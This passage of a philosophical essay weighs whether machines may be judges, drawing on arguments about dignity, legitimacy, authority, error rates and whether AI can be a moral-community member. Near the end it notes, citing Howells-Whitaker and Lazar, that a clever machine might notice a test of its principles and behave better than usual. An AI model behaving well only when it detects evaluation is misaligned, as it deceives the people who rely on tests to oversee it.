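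This suggestion is risky for anyone who wants human judges. If people miss only the presence of human beings, critics will call that humanity-fetishism unless someone can say what the human framework adds. Tasioulas has the start of an answer, because he thinks juries widen reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens judge. A jury would then lack one of his values but have more reciprocity. The defendant also watches twelve people listen to her for days, which may be worth something even if they never tell her why they convicted her.

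Critics may also say that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when many real ones hide their reasons or barely listen. He replies that a human judge *could* do better, so people can reasonably hope for it. But being ignored by someone who could have listened can also be worse. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that when someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much by accident as from contempt, but you resent only the contempt. A judge who could listen but doesn't has slighted you in a way that a machine incapable of listening has not, although the officials who sent you to the machine may have.

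### Bearing the moral weight

Two articles in the journal *Philosophy of AI* (2026) discuss judging and dignity. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers the thought that, because people are so biased, "we do one another a disservice by not turning to the machine". She argues against it:

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's name for the respect we owe people simply as moral agents.
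2. When a decision could change someone's life and the decider has special duties to them, as a judge or a doctor does, this respect requires the decider to "bear the moral weight". She must grasp what the decision means for this particular life and stand behind it.
3. AI can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness, no emotions and no share in human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such decisions to AI denies people respect, even if human experts would have reached the same ones.

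The second premise is the unusual one. To see why someone might accept it, suppose a neighbour runs over your dog and has an assistant write the apology. The letter may be perfect, but you wanted the neighbour to be sorry. Some things, like apologies, are worth having only from someone who means them. A criminal conviction is a little like an apology if, as Duff thinks, the court uses it to tell the offender, on her fellow citizens' behalf, that she did wrong. An order that a builder pay a homeowner $4,000 is much less like one, because the homeowner mainly wants the money.

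The premise also counts against a human judge who sentences forty people in a morning without paying attention. Susienka would probably accept that, since she thinks such decisions "ought not leave us cold". The third premise is a claim about what machines can do, but she adds that even a machine able to bear the weight of such decisions would lack the obligations that people already have to one another, so her argument involves membership as well as capacity.

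Susienka also thinks handing over hard decisions harms the people who used to make them. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when citizens stop feeling responsible for their society. A judge who has to send a man to prison under a harsh law has a reason to keep asking whether the law is right. This may be a good reason for a society to keep human judges, but it doesn't show that the court owes the defendant one, because the purpose of a trial isn't the judge's moral education.

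In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons hold that no technology can reduce the dignity every person has, although people can fail to respect it. Their main concern is social dignity, the standing that goes with a role. If a stranger spits near an off-duty judge's feet without knowing who she is, he insults her but not her office. They argue that judges owe much of their standing to giving reasons, and will lose that standing if they end up supervising software whose outputs they can't explain. So they want AI to assist judges without replacing them.

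They consider an obvious objection, that a loss of respect for judges might be acceptable if it brought fairer sentences and fewer prisoners. They answer that AI doesn't yet bring enough benefit to justify that loss, and that human involvement also protects the people in court, who need to be able to question a decision. The first answer could stop holding as the machines improve. The second is about litigants, and it returns to Tasioulas's point about explanation. The judges' own standing can't entitle a litigant to a human judge, just as the standing of scribes didn't entitle readers to handwritten books.

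### A clerk, a coin and a breathalyser

If a machine judge insults people, it may be because it treats them as things, doesn't understand them, or leaves them with no one to answer back to. Other ways of deciding share some of these features, and people object to only some of those methods.

In England, a driver commits an offence if 100 millilitres of his breath contain more than 35 micrograms of alcohol. A breathalyser takes the reading, and if it was working properly, the driver has little left to dispute. It measures the alcohol in his breath and nothing about him as a person, but few drivers call this an indignity. Most would prefer it to a police officer who judged them by their walk. If a friend secretly poured vodka into the driver's orange juice, he is still guilty, but he can ask the court not to ban him from driving. For that he needs someone to hear his explanation, which a breathalyser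 can't do.

A decision made by chance also involves no understanding of the person it affects. In January 2018, election officials in Virginia settled a tied race for the state legislature by drawing a name from a bowl. The loser had no reason to complain of being misunderstood, because the votes were equal and there was nothing left to understand. The pickpocket whom Judge Friess sentenced by tossing a coin did have reason to complain, even though a human being tossed it. He might have had a sick child or a clean record, and neither could affect the result.

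Suppose a benefits clerk adds up an applicant's points from a chart, turns her down, and says there's nothing he can do when she explains that the file describes somebody else. Although he is human, she gets no more from him than she would from a program that adds up the same points. A court can unintentionally lead its judges to act like this clerk. Stern cites a report that Chinese courts have used an AI platform called Phoenix in more than 15,000 cases, and that its tasks include drafting judgments for a judge to review and sign. If the judge signs the drafts without reviewing them, the parties get nothing from her but a signature.

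In these examples, people resent having something relevant to say when nobody will let it change the result. Species doesn't explain the difference, since the coin and the clerk both involve a human decider and the breathalyser doesn't. The breathalyser may be acceptable only because a human court stands behind it, and the examples don't show that people would accept courts with no human beings in them. But they do show that the human being is there to listen and to change the result when there is good reason. A machine that could hear about the vodka, see why it mattered and lift the ban would be doing the same thing, unless Tasioulas and Susienka are right that it couldn't really answer for its decision.

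### A right to a good machine

Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, though Susienka mistakenly lists him among its advocates. He is mainly thinking of decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare or bail, so his argument leaves out many trials. He also says that machines shouldn't make ethical or morally charged judgments, so he and Tasioulas disagree less than they seem to.

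Huq points out that a criminal court can confuse a defendant as much as any algorithm. Facing a person can also be more humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines your failings in public, may dislike you, and may spend very little time on your case. Officials don't always give reasons, either. The US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case.

Susienka complains that an AI system would give her only "a report about people like me". Huq replies to this kind of worry that machines can use facts about an individual, and that people generalise too. But he recognises that statistics can be the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Because it is usually blue, the laptop's owner, who is out, believes it is blue now, while a friend believes this because she is looking at the screen. If the screen had been red, only the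 friend would have noticed. When a court blames someone for a past act, it should want evidence like the friend's. But this limits the evidence a court may use, and it applies to human judges as well.

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, tells a story that seems to prove the need for human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the story troubling but draws a different lesson from it:

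1. Every way of deciding makes some mistakes, so a mistake alone doesn't show that the government wronged anyone.
2. People can instead demand a method that makes few mistakes and doesn't discriminate.
3. In bulk decisions, a good machine often meets this demand better than a person, and people who review its decisions often make them worse.
4. So people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human one.

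In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq means more than this, since the right he proposes also covers privacy, equality and fair procedure. He restates the idea in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, where he imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low marks. If the marks were right and the human reviewers gave in, the appeals would add errors.

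Evidence supports his third premise. When probation officers overrode a risk tool's predictions, the predictions became less accurate. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges grew, and in some places they almost doubled. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, but they still object to automated decisions, arguing that these rely too much on what can be counted and that this changes the nature of the decision.

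Catherine Taylor's case is different from the probation officers' because someone who looks into a mistaken identity is checking a fact, while an officer who overrides a risk score is replacing a prediction with one that is usually less accurate. Huq warns that dishonest applicants will ask for checks too, and a reviewer won't always be able to tell them from honest ones. But even if a superb system mixed up only one applicant in a million, it would be hard to tell that applicant that she has no complaint because the tool works so well for everyone else.

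Huq also asks why it should matter that a human being comes in at the end. People design every such tool, choose its data and test it, so every machine decision already contains a good deal of human judgment. Catherine Taylor's case suggests an answer. The designers had never heard of her, so only someone who came in later could learn that the file was wrong. This is a strong argument for letting her reply to the decision, but it doesn't yet show that a human must read the reply, since a language model could compare two birth dates as well as anyone.

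Huq suspects that the remaining demand for a human judge is little more than an aesthetic preference, and The Regulatory Review expects that it may fade in time. Many insults depend on custom. In some countries it is rude to hand someone a gift with your left hand, and a considerate visitor uses the right, even though the rule could have been different. Similarly, if people today feel degraded when a machine sentences them, a court has a reason to avoid it, but that reason would disappear if their grandchildren did not feel that way.

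### Asking for a machine

Some people would feel more degraded by a human judge than by a machine. Tasioulas repeats a finding from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that one judge in the American asylum system admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, even though cases were assigned at random. An applicant who drew the first judge might well ask for a machine. So might someone who can't afford a lawyer. Tamez and Symons mention that Richard Posner retired as an appeals judge partly because his colleagues often treated such people with disdain.

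Stern adds that machines may look better where politics has captured the courts, because even a well-meaning judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones there. But she notes that the government or a private company may influence how the machine works. A litigant who turns to a machine to escape prejudice may still meet it. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend. According to Susienka, it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, although the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms. A machine that learns from the decisions of prejudiced judges may also repeat their prejudice.

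So the asylum seeker's claim is to have her case decided on its merits, whether by a human or a machine. If the machine is the only fair judge available, it would be strange to refuse it to her in the name of her own dignity.

### Giving up the claim

Susienka doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges "if that is what they want". This fits her argument about respect, because a person who asks for a machine is exercising the judgment we are supposed to respect.

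Dignity arguments don't always allow this. In 1991 a French mayor banned a nightclub show in which customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who wore padding and made his living this way. Wackenheim fought the ban, saying that it took away his job and that his dignity lay in having one. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 on the ground that the show offended human dignity. On that view, dignity belongs partly to everyone, so one person can't waive it. Anyone who applies this view to human judges must be ready to tell the asylum seeker that she has to go before the 5% judge for the sake of humanity's dignity, which few people would want to do.

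Other limits on waiver are easier to defend. If Tom would like a machine and Chris wouldn't, Tom can give up only his own claim. In a criminal case the public has an interest too, especially if Susienka is right that citizens need to keep making hard decisions. American law already limits jury waivers in this way. A defendant in federal court can give up her right to a jury, but the Supreme Court held in 1965 that she can't insist on doing so if the prosecution or the court objects.

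The choice to accept a machine judge also has to be free. More than nine in ten criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and many defendants give up their right to a trial because they fear a much longer sentence if they lose. Long waits for a human judge could put the same kind of pressure on people to accept a machine. Tasioulas reports 30 million pending cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A tenant who can have a machine judge today or a human judge in six years will probably take the machine, but she hasn't given up her claim to a human judge if the court didn't offer one in time to save her home.

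## Can membership make a judge legitimate?

A litigant who agrees to a machine judge binds only herself. Most people who come before a court never agreed to its judge, and the losers have to pay or go to prison anyway. So a court's right to decide must come from something other than each person's agreement. Political philosophers disagree about what that is, and some of their theories support the membership condition better than others.

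### Authority as a service

The Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authorities earn their position by helping the people they command. He developed this view, the service conception, in the 1980s and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which also appeared in Spanish as *El problema de la autoridad*. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if it meets two conditions:

- **Normal justification.** You act better on the reasons you already have if you try to follow the authority's directives than if you don't.
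- **Independence.** The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.

Raz's example is the safety of medicines. You already have a reason not to poison anyone, and the regulators know far more than you do about which drugs are dangerous. When you follow their rules, you do what you already had reason to do. The rules might have no authority over you if they served the drug companies instead of patients.

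A court can help people in the same way. If Tom promised Chris ten shillings, he already has a reason to pay, and a court that is reliable about promises helps him act on it. The judge's origins don't matter, so if a New Zealander or a machine is more reliable than a local judge, normal justification favours the outsider. A local judge's knowledge of how people live matters only if it helps the judge decide well. Raz was relaxed about letting devices decide for us, and he mentions alarm clocks and speed limiters as ordinary ways of getting ourselves to do what we have reason to do.

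Membership might still matter because of independence, the value of people deciding for themselves. Raz points out that parents should leave some choices to their children even when the parents would choose better, because children learn by choosing. Where custom lets people pick their own spouses, nobody else can do it for them, however wise. He adds that we aren't wholly ourselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of our decisions, a concern that applies to human deciders as well as machines.

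The value of deciding for oneself makes little difference in an ordinary lawsuit. The parties can't both decide who owes what, because they disagree, which is why they need a court. But perhaps a whole people should decide some matters for itself even if an outsider would decide them better, just as a person should choose their own spouse. When the House of Lords held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, it was partly deciding what English people's standards now were. If that is one of those matters, no outsider could have decided it for them.

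Raz wrote about individuals, so extending his view to a people requires a further argument that the people decides for itself whenever one of its own judges decides. The extension also covers only open questions, because where a statute settles the answer, the people's representatives have already made the choice, and anyone who applies the statute accurately is acceptable. On open questions, the argument excludes foreign judges, such as New Zealanders, as well as machines.

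Membership could also matter to a judge's legitimacy if we had a duty to accept only fellow members as judges. Similarly, some people believe they have a duty to obey whoever the majority elects. Raz doesn't endorse this belief, but he says that if it is right, they act on that duty by obeying, and normal justification is easily met. Anyone who claims the duty about judges would still have to show that it exists, and the service conception doesn't help show that.

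### Being right and being the boss

Critics of Raz object that he describes who is *fit* to have authority, not who has it. Many people would make a good prime minister, for example, but only one has the job. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that normal justification is an inadequate test for political authorities. Raz answers that political authorities have to coordinate large numbers of people, and sometimes use force, so only a body that people mostly obey can meet his conditions. On this view, a machine has no authority if people ignore its rulings, however well it decides cases. Raz leaves open whether this answer is enough.

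Reliability and effectiveness don't seem to be enough to make a judge legitimate. Suppose the stranger who worked out what the builder owed hires some large men to collect the money, and does this so often and so accurately that the whole street begins to obey her. It's still hard to see what gives her the right to do it.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American political philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is a doctor may know what you should eat, but she can't order you to eat it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. If a machine outscores every judge in Ohio on a legal test, it is an expert, but Ohioans would need another argument for making it a judge.

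This defeats the quick argument from accuracy, but it doesn't save the membership condition, because we can ask the same question about a member. Your neighbor may have lived in Ohio all her life, but she can't fine you for parking either. The person being judged also doesn't always have to be a member. Nobody thinks a French tourist who steals a car in Cleveland is exempt from judgment because he and his judge belong to different political communities.

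Estlund holds that power over others needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He uses this to reject rule by experts. If educated people had extra votes, someone could reasonably suspect that they share a bias nobody has yet identified. He prefers procedures that do better than chance at finding good answers without ranking people by wisdom. His model is a jury's verdict, because it binds people even when it is mistaken, provided the trial was a decent way of looking for the truth.

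People could also suspect that a machine has a prejudice nobody has found, though good evidence might make that suspicion unreasonable. But a litigant could also reasonably reject a rule that gave her a worse judge only because the judge was local.

### Who is above whom?

Niko Kolodny starts from what it is like to live under someone's power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person as an inferior. A judge can send a defendant to prison and the defendant can't do the same to her, so her power needs a justification that will satisfy someone who is her equal. Kolodny thinks it helps that she holds an office bound by rules and accountable to a public in which each citizen has an equal say.

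In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Daniel Viehoff compares citizens to friends. If one of two friends owns the only car and uses this to win every argument about where they go, they are no longer friends on equal terms, even if she picks good places. If they agree to take turns choosing, each has a reason to accept the other's choice, even when she thinks it is mistaken. Viehoff believes democratic decisions can bind citizens for a similar reason.

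Both theories are about relations between people, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a machine. A machine judge could be a superior, an instrument of the people who run it, or neither.

A program that a county rents by the month is a tool. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls such systems Automatic Authorities. His paper *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* defines them as "automated computational systems used to exercise power over us", which determine what we may know, what we may have and what our options are. If people *use* the system to exercise power, then the power is theirs, and they are to blame for any harm they do with it.

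A practice in China's courts shows how easy it is to overlook the people behind a system. Chesterman explains in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* that Chinese courts once relied on senior judges to review rulings for consistency. This proved impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. Software now issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed ruling departs too far from past ones. A judge who changes her ruling after such a warning may feel that she is deferring to a machine, but she is also deferring to whoever decided what counts as abnormal.

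A machine would be a superior if it had purposes of its own and nobody could overrule it. Kolodny's claim is against inferiority to other *persons*, so he would have to decide whether the machine was one, though the answer might not matter to someone who regularly had to plead with it. Making the machine a member of the community wouldn't help, because a member can still be a superior, as kings are even though they usually belong to the nations they rule.

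Suppose instead that the machine has no purposes and its operators can neither direct nor predict its rulings. Its power is then more like a river's, which can ruin you without looking down on you. But the officials who let the machine decide cases could have chosen otherwise, and they are responsible for leaving it in place.

So unless the machine is itself a superior, the relational theories apply to the people who control it. Suppose a foreign company could alter Ohio's machine judge overnight. Ohioans would have a serious complaint about membership, because outsiders would have power over them that they couldn't check. The complaint would be just as serious if the company replaced the program with a human employee who took its orders. But if Ohio could inspect, correct and dismiss its judge, it would matter much less where the judge came from. Membership is therefore more plausible as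 a condition on whoever controls the judge than on the judge.

Members also matter to Lazar, but as the people who are owed an explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* describes a lecture in which he argued that people with power must use it in the right way as well as for the right purpose. He thinks reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to those members. A program whose owner keeps its workings secret would fail this requirement, as would a local judge who never gave reasons, but an outsider who explained herself well could meet it.

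Some philosophers ask for more than explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in enforcing orders from having a *right* to obedience, and reports that some theorists connect that right with rulers and subjects recognising each other as free and equal. A program that recognises nobody couldn't take part in this mutual recognition, and neither would a human judge who despised the defendants, but the officials who run the program could.

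### When the legislature appoints the machine

Suppose Ohio's legislature holds public hearings and then passes a statute that makes a machine the judge of all claims under $1,000. The machine would have the authorisation that the stranger with the hired men lacked. Would it need anything else to be a legitimate judge?

Human judges don't have everyone's consent, so that can't be what makes them legitimate. Consent matters more in private settlements. Chesterman notes that eBay has long helped its users settle tens of millions of disputes a year online, and people can choose whether to trade there. But Raz holds that a promise binds only if the person can grasp what they are promising, and that a promise to become someone's slave never binds. A shopper who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms has hardly chosen who will judge their disputes.

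Legitimacy doesn't depend on popularity either. Stone and Mittelstadt, in a paper about automated decision systems, complain that writers often mistake public acceptance, fairness, accuracy or efficiency for legitimacy. A program that 80% of Ohioans liked would still need to be appointed, and one that the legislature appointed but 80% disliked would be in the same position as an unpopular human judge.

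*A Public Conception of Political Authority* offers a better candidate for what is missing. It argues that consent and fair lawmaking aren't enough, and that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name" and not merely "for us". A financial adviser acts for you, whereas an ambassador who signs a treaty acts in her country's name and commits its citizens to keeping it.

German courts open their judgments with the words "In the name of the people". A machine could print those words, but they would be true only if the people could take responsibility for its rulings as their own. To do that, the people would need to know roughly how it decides and be able to change it. If a legislature bought the cheapest system without asking how it worked, the machine would act for the people as a hired adviser does, but they could not take responsibility for its rulings as their own.

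A better statute could fix much of this by requiring officials to publish the machine's test results and letting legislators correct a line of rulings they think is wrong. It should also end the appointment if the seller changes the program, because the legislature hasn't approved the new version. A human judge may change her mind about the law, but a supplier can't replace her with someone else.

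A people might reasonably refuse to appoint an outsider to some courts, whatever the terms. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, separates institutions that embody a group's identity from those that merely perform a function, and judges them by different standards. A land registry performs a function, and people want it to be correct. The Samoan court that decides who leads a family may partly express what it is to be Samoan. A court for claims under $1,000 is much more like the registry.

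If machines also cast the votes in Ohio's legislature, its statute could no longer show that the people of Ohio had authorised their judge. According to a summary by MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, he and Lorenzo Manuali argue in a paper that language models shouldn't make formal democratic decisions, although they could improve the public discussion around them.

### The case for automating the law

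So far, a legislature *may* appoint a machine. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, thinks that societies ought to automate the law as much as possible. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The point of the rule of law is that people live under principles that officials apply impartially, to everyone's benefit.
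2. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, and they can't work out everything that the principles imply.
3. Machines could be free of these failings, because their designers work at leisure, away from the pressure of a real case, while other people check for bias.
4. So anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to administer it as far as possible.

He adds that a machine judge would need only the part of morality that judging requires, because a legal system divides its labour. Nobody expects a detective to be good at choosing juries, for example. The machine would also have to do its part only as well as fallible people do.

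MacIntosh knows that many lawyers see law as a continuing argument over what ambiguous rules should mean, rather than a set of clear rules to apply literally. For them he imagines another machine. It picks at random one of the interpretations the parties offer, then searches past cases for premises that support it. If it finds none, it tries another. Readers who didn't know how the machine worked might find its rulings perfectly plausible, and he concludes that "good enough is all that law ever is".

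This machine is like Judge Friess's coin toss, only better documented, and the pickpocket's complaint applies to it too. It's also an odd thing to build in the name of the rule of law. Two tenants with identical leases and arguments could get opposite rulings on the same afternoon, with only a random number to explain the difference.

MacIntosh is more persuasive about work that is already close to mechanical. He points out that no human ever looks at most people's tax returns. But he accepts that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that blindly obeyed every statute wouldn't fully understand what law is.

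One of his own examples exposes a bigger gap in his argument. Suppose we want to arm one side in a civil war but fear that it will use our weapons for revenge. MacIntosh suggests that it might be more just to use autonomous weapons that *we* have programmed. They might well be more temperate, but that wouldn't give us the right to decide which people in another country live or die. In an earlier draft, *Firing, Forgetting* (2014), MacIntosh says that who or what makes the last decision before a weapon kills matters less than whether the decision is right. Estlund would still ask what makes the decision-maker the boss. The rule of law is supposed to restrain everyone with power, including the people who write the programs.

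### Three hundred wrong decisions

Even so, MacIntosh is right that human failings harm people. The following example uses invented numbers to quantify the harm of keeping human judges.

Suppose a state's courts decide 10,000 cases a year. Human judges get 8% of them wrong, or 800 cases, while a machine would get 5% wrong, or 500. If the state reserves judging for members of the community, and no machine counts as a member, it accepts 300 extra wrong decisions every year.

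The 300 is a net figure. Suppose 200 cases are so confusing that both the judges and the machine get them wrong. Then the judges are wrong in 600 cases that the machine would get right, and the machine would be wrong in 300 that the judges get right. By keeping its judges, the state fails someone in each of those 600 cases and protects someone in each of the other 300. The state usually can't tell any of these people which group they are in.

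How much this matters depends on the cases. If they are all $40 parking fines, the extra mistakes add up to $12,000 a year, which a state might sensibly pay to keep human magistrates. But if each mistake sends an innocent person to prison for a year, the extra mistakes made each year add up to 300 years of wrongful imprisonment.

Requiring a judge to be a member can do more harm when the stakes are high, but that is also when people care most about who judges them, especially if a court convicts on behalf of their fellow citizens, as Duff thinks it does. High stakes alone therefore don't show that the requirement should be dropped. It is easier to drop for small claims, because few people mind much who decides them and a cheap, quick decision is valuable.

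Membership is hard to defend as a requirement that holds regardless of error rates. Suppose human judges got 40% of 10,000 cases a year wrong and a machine got 0.1% wrong. Excluding the machine would lead to 3,990 more wrong decisions a year, and hardly anyone would defend that to the people who suffered from them. Tasioulas accepts that communities must weigh what they lose with a machine judge against what they gain, and the case for role-reversibility can also be outweighed.

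Lack of authorisation, by contrast, is an absolute bar, though a legislature can remove it. If nobody with the right to appoint the machine has done so, it has no right to decide, just as the stranger with the hired men has none. This holds even if the machine is wrong only once in a thousand cases, although such accuracy gives the legislature a reason to appoint it. Whether the candidate is a member is something for the legislature to consider when it chooses, along with accuracy, cost and delay.

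Legal systems already give up some accuracy for the sake of other values. American courts often refuse to hear reliable evidence because the police found it in an illegal search, and some guilty people go free as a result. Hong Kong's citizenship rule for its Chief Justice would exclude an Australian even if she were the best lawyer available. These rules show that a community may sacrifice some accuracy for another value, but they don't establish how much accuracy it may sacrifice.

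The state might also be able to keep human judges for less. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet worked out what happens when several people who are each more often right than wrong decide by majority. Suppose three judges hear every case, each is wrong 8% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018

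That is about 182 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases, far fewer than the machine's 500. Real judges went to similar law schools and hear the same lying witness, so their mistakes aren't independent and the improvement would be smaller. The state would also need three times as many judges. But the 300 extra wrong decisions come from having human judges sit alone, and a state that wants to keep human judges should find out what better arrangements would cost. Running three identical copies of the machine wouldn't bring the same improvement, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

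### Who counts the mistakes?

No real court knows its own equivalents of the 8% and the 5%. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, looks for ways to find them, starting with baseball, where people can count the errors. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong. The top minor league has used a radar system that even its critics admit is much more accurate.

Hasday uses these robot umpires to test whether anyone who concedes that a robot judge is more accurate can still reasonably object to it. He thinks the umpires give no support to such objections. For example, some critics miss catchers' skill at making a bad pitch look good, but he sees no reason for baseball to encourage players to fool the umpire. However, baseball is a weak test of objections about legitimacy, because the players have all agreed to play and an umpire's call can't send anyone to prison.

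Even in baseball, people had to decide what accuracy meant. The official strike zone is three-dimensional, and the machine called strikes on pitches that barely clipped it. Human umpires usually called those pitches balls, as players expected. The league changed the machine's zone to two dimensions.

Hasday says that people who claim a machine is more accurate in court need to agree on what a proceeding is for, choose a way to measure success, and show that the machine does better by that measure. Bail hearings look promising because a judge mainly has to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime before trial. Hasday quotes one estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants.

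Critics dispute every part of this. Some think bail decisions should also reduce racial disparities. Others point out that a mother who misses a hearing because her child is ill hasn't fled, and that arrests partly measure where the police patrol. Others deny that the software predicts better than people do. In most of the law, it is harder to measure how well judges decide than it is with bail. People disagree about whether sentences should punish, deter or reform. Lawyers broadly agree that a court should find out what the parties to a contract intended, but Hasday can't think of a way to measure how well judges do this.

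He also rejects Volokh's blind panel as a measure, because an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a court fines a father for pushing a baby stroller through it. A brilliant opinion defending the fine might make you less sure that it is absurd, but you might still think it is.

Hasday would instead measure how often higher courts agree with a judge. This is practical, but it would make senior human judges the standard of correctness. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final." Under Hasday's measure, a machine could prove better than trial judges, but never better than the highest court, and it would score well for copying that court's prejudices.

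So before anyone can hold 300 wrong decisions against human judges, someone has to define a wrong decision, and that definition will settle many of the questions people go to court about. Members have their best claim to authority in setting it. The people who live under the law should decide whether a missed hearing counts as flight, or whether a sentence should deter or reform, much as the league decides the strike zone. They could set these standards themselves and still let a machine decide the cases.

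## Could a machine be a member of the moral community?

If the people who live under a law should decide what counts as a mistake in applying it, someone has to decide who those people are. Suppose Ohio holds a public meeting to settle whether a missed hearing counts as flight, and the robot raised in Toledo asks to speak. It has neighbours and a car loan, and one of its school friends is in jail for missing a hearing. Should the people at the meeting hear the robot as a member of their community, or only as an interesting machine?

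The two obvious answers to what makes a being a member of the moral community both cause trouble for the rule that judges must be members. The first is that a being earns membership through its abilities, such as keeping promises or following an argument. Any being with the right abilities is then a member, so the membership condition is really a capacity condition. The second is that membership comes with being born human. This admits every baby and excludes every robot, but it turns the rule into a species condition and brings back the charge of speciesism. Unless there is another answer, the membership condition is not distinct from the other two.

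The New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar point about the law in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*. He considers four possible bases for legal personhood: species, contracts, communities and capacities. He notes that if being human matters because humans have certain abilities or relationships, the species view reduces to one of the other three. If it matters for no further reason, our rights depend on our genes, but nobody needs a genetic test to find out whether they have a right to life.

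### A copy made last night

The dilemma fails for a political community, because the Ohioan and the Norwegian who applied for the same judgeship differ only in where they have lived and what they have taken part in.

Perhaps the moral community works the same way. Suppose a factory made a perfect copy of the robot from Toledo last night, including its memories. The two robots have the same abilities, and neither is human. But the copy never went to the local school, although it remembers doing so, and it never signed for the car. If a neighbour once lent the first robot a ladder, the copy doesn't owe him a favour. The family might come to love the copy too, but they would be starting afresh. If the first robot belongs among these people in a way that the copy doesn't yet, its abilities can't be what makes it belong.

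The robot did need certain abilities to form these ties, which a toaster couldn't form even after thirty years in a family's kitchen. But membership could require some further event as well, as marriage does. Two people can't marry unless they understand what they are agreeing to, but understanding it doesn't make them married.

This makes room for a third answer, but it raises a problem. Most of the robot's ties, like a marriage, need both parties to take part. If membership depends on such ties, people could keep every machine out by declining to form them.

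The same problem is worse for the idea that membership consists in mutual recognition. If people become members by being recognised as members, then slaveholders who refused to recognise the people they enslaved weren't overlooking anything. That can't be right, because enslaved people already had a claim to recognition. Explaining what that claim rested on brings us back to the two earlier answers, their abilities or their humanity.

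Some philosophers would rather give up the search for such a basis. Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, recommend looking at relational ethics, which starts from how we meet and respond to others instead of from properties such as consciousness. The approach explains why people feel uneasy when someone kicks a robot dog. But a hermit keeps his full moral status even if everyone has forgotten him, and loving a doll doesn't give it any. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, regards the approach as a new way of putting human beings at the centre, which seems fair if a robot's standing depends on how people feel about it.

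So a shared history can explain why someone belongs but not who has a claim to be let in, and the dilemma still applies to that claim.

### Rawls's two moral powers

The American philosopher John Rawls gave an answer based on ability. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wanted a description of citizens that people of any religion or philosophy could accept, so he left out souls and theories of the mind. He described citizens as having two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act on fair terms for living together. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Rawls held that anyone who has both powers to a minimum degree is "a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice".

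In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that a machine could have both powers without feeling anything:

1. On Rawls's account, the two moral powers are enough to make someone a person for political purposes, and his definition doesn't mention sentience.
2. Understanding and applying principles of justice are intellectual abilities, and they don't require feelings.
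3. Acting *from* those principles, and not merely in line with them, means keeping to them even when it would pay to break them. Engineers could build a machine that does this.
4. A conception of the good is a set of aims that its owner can revise and pursue, and these needn't involve feelings either.
5. So a machine that felt nothing could be a person.

The third step depends on why Rawls cared about acting from principle. He worried about factions that respect a constitution only until they are strong enough to discard it. Such factions are dangerous because of what they will do when the balance of power changes, even if they feel warmly about the constitution now. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing a machine for this by placing it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, to see whether it supports the same rules. They acknowledge that a clever machine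 might notice the test and behave better than usual.

For the fourth step, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Rawls would accept this as a conception of the good. A critic could object that nothing can be good *for* a machine that feels nothing. They answer that this objection assumes a disputed theory of well-being, and Rawls designed his account to avoid such theories. They add that for Rawls, people's aims have a claim on society because people have chosen them, regardless of how strongly they feel about them.

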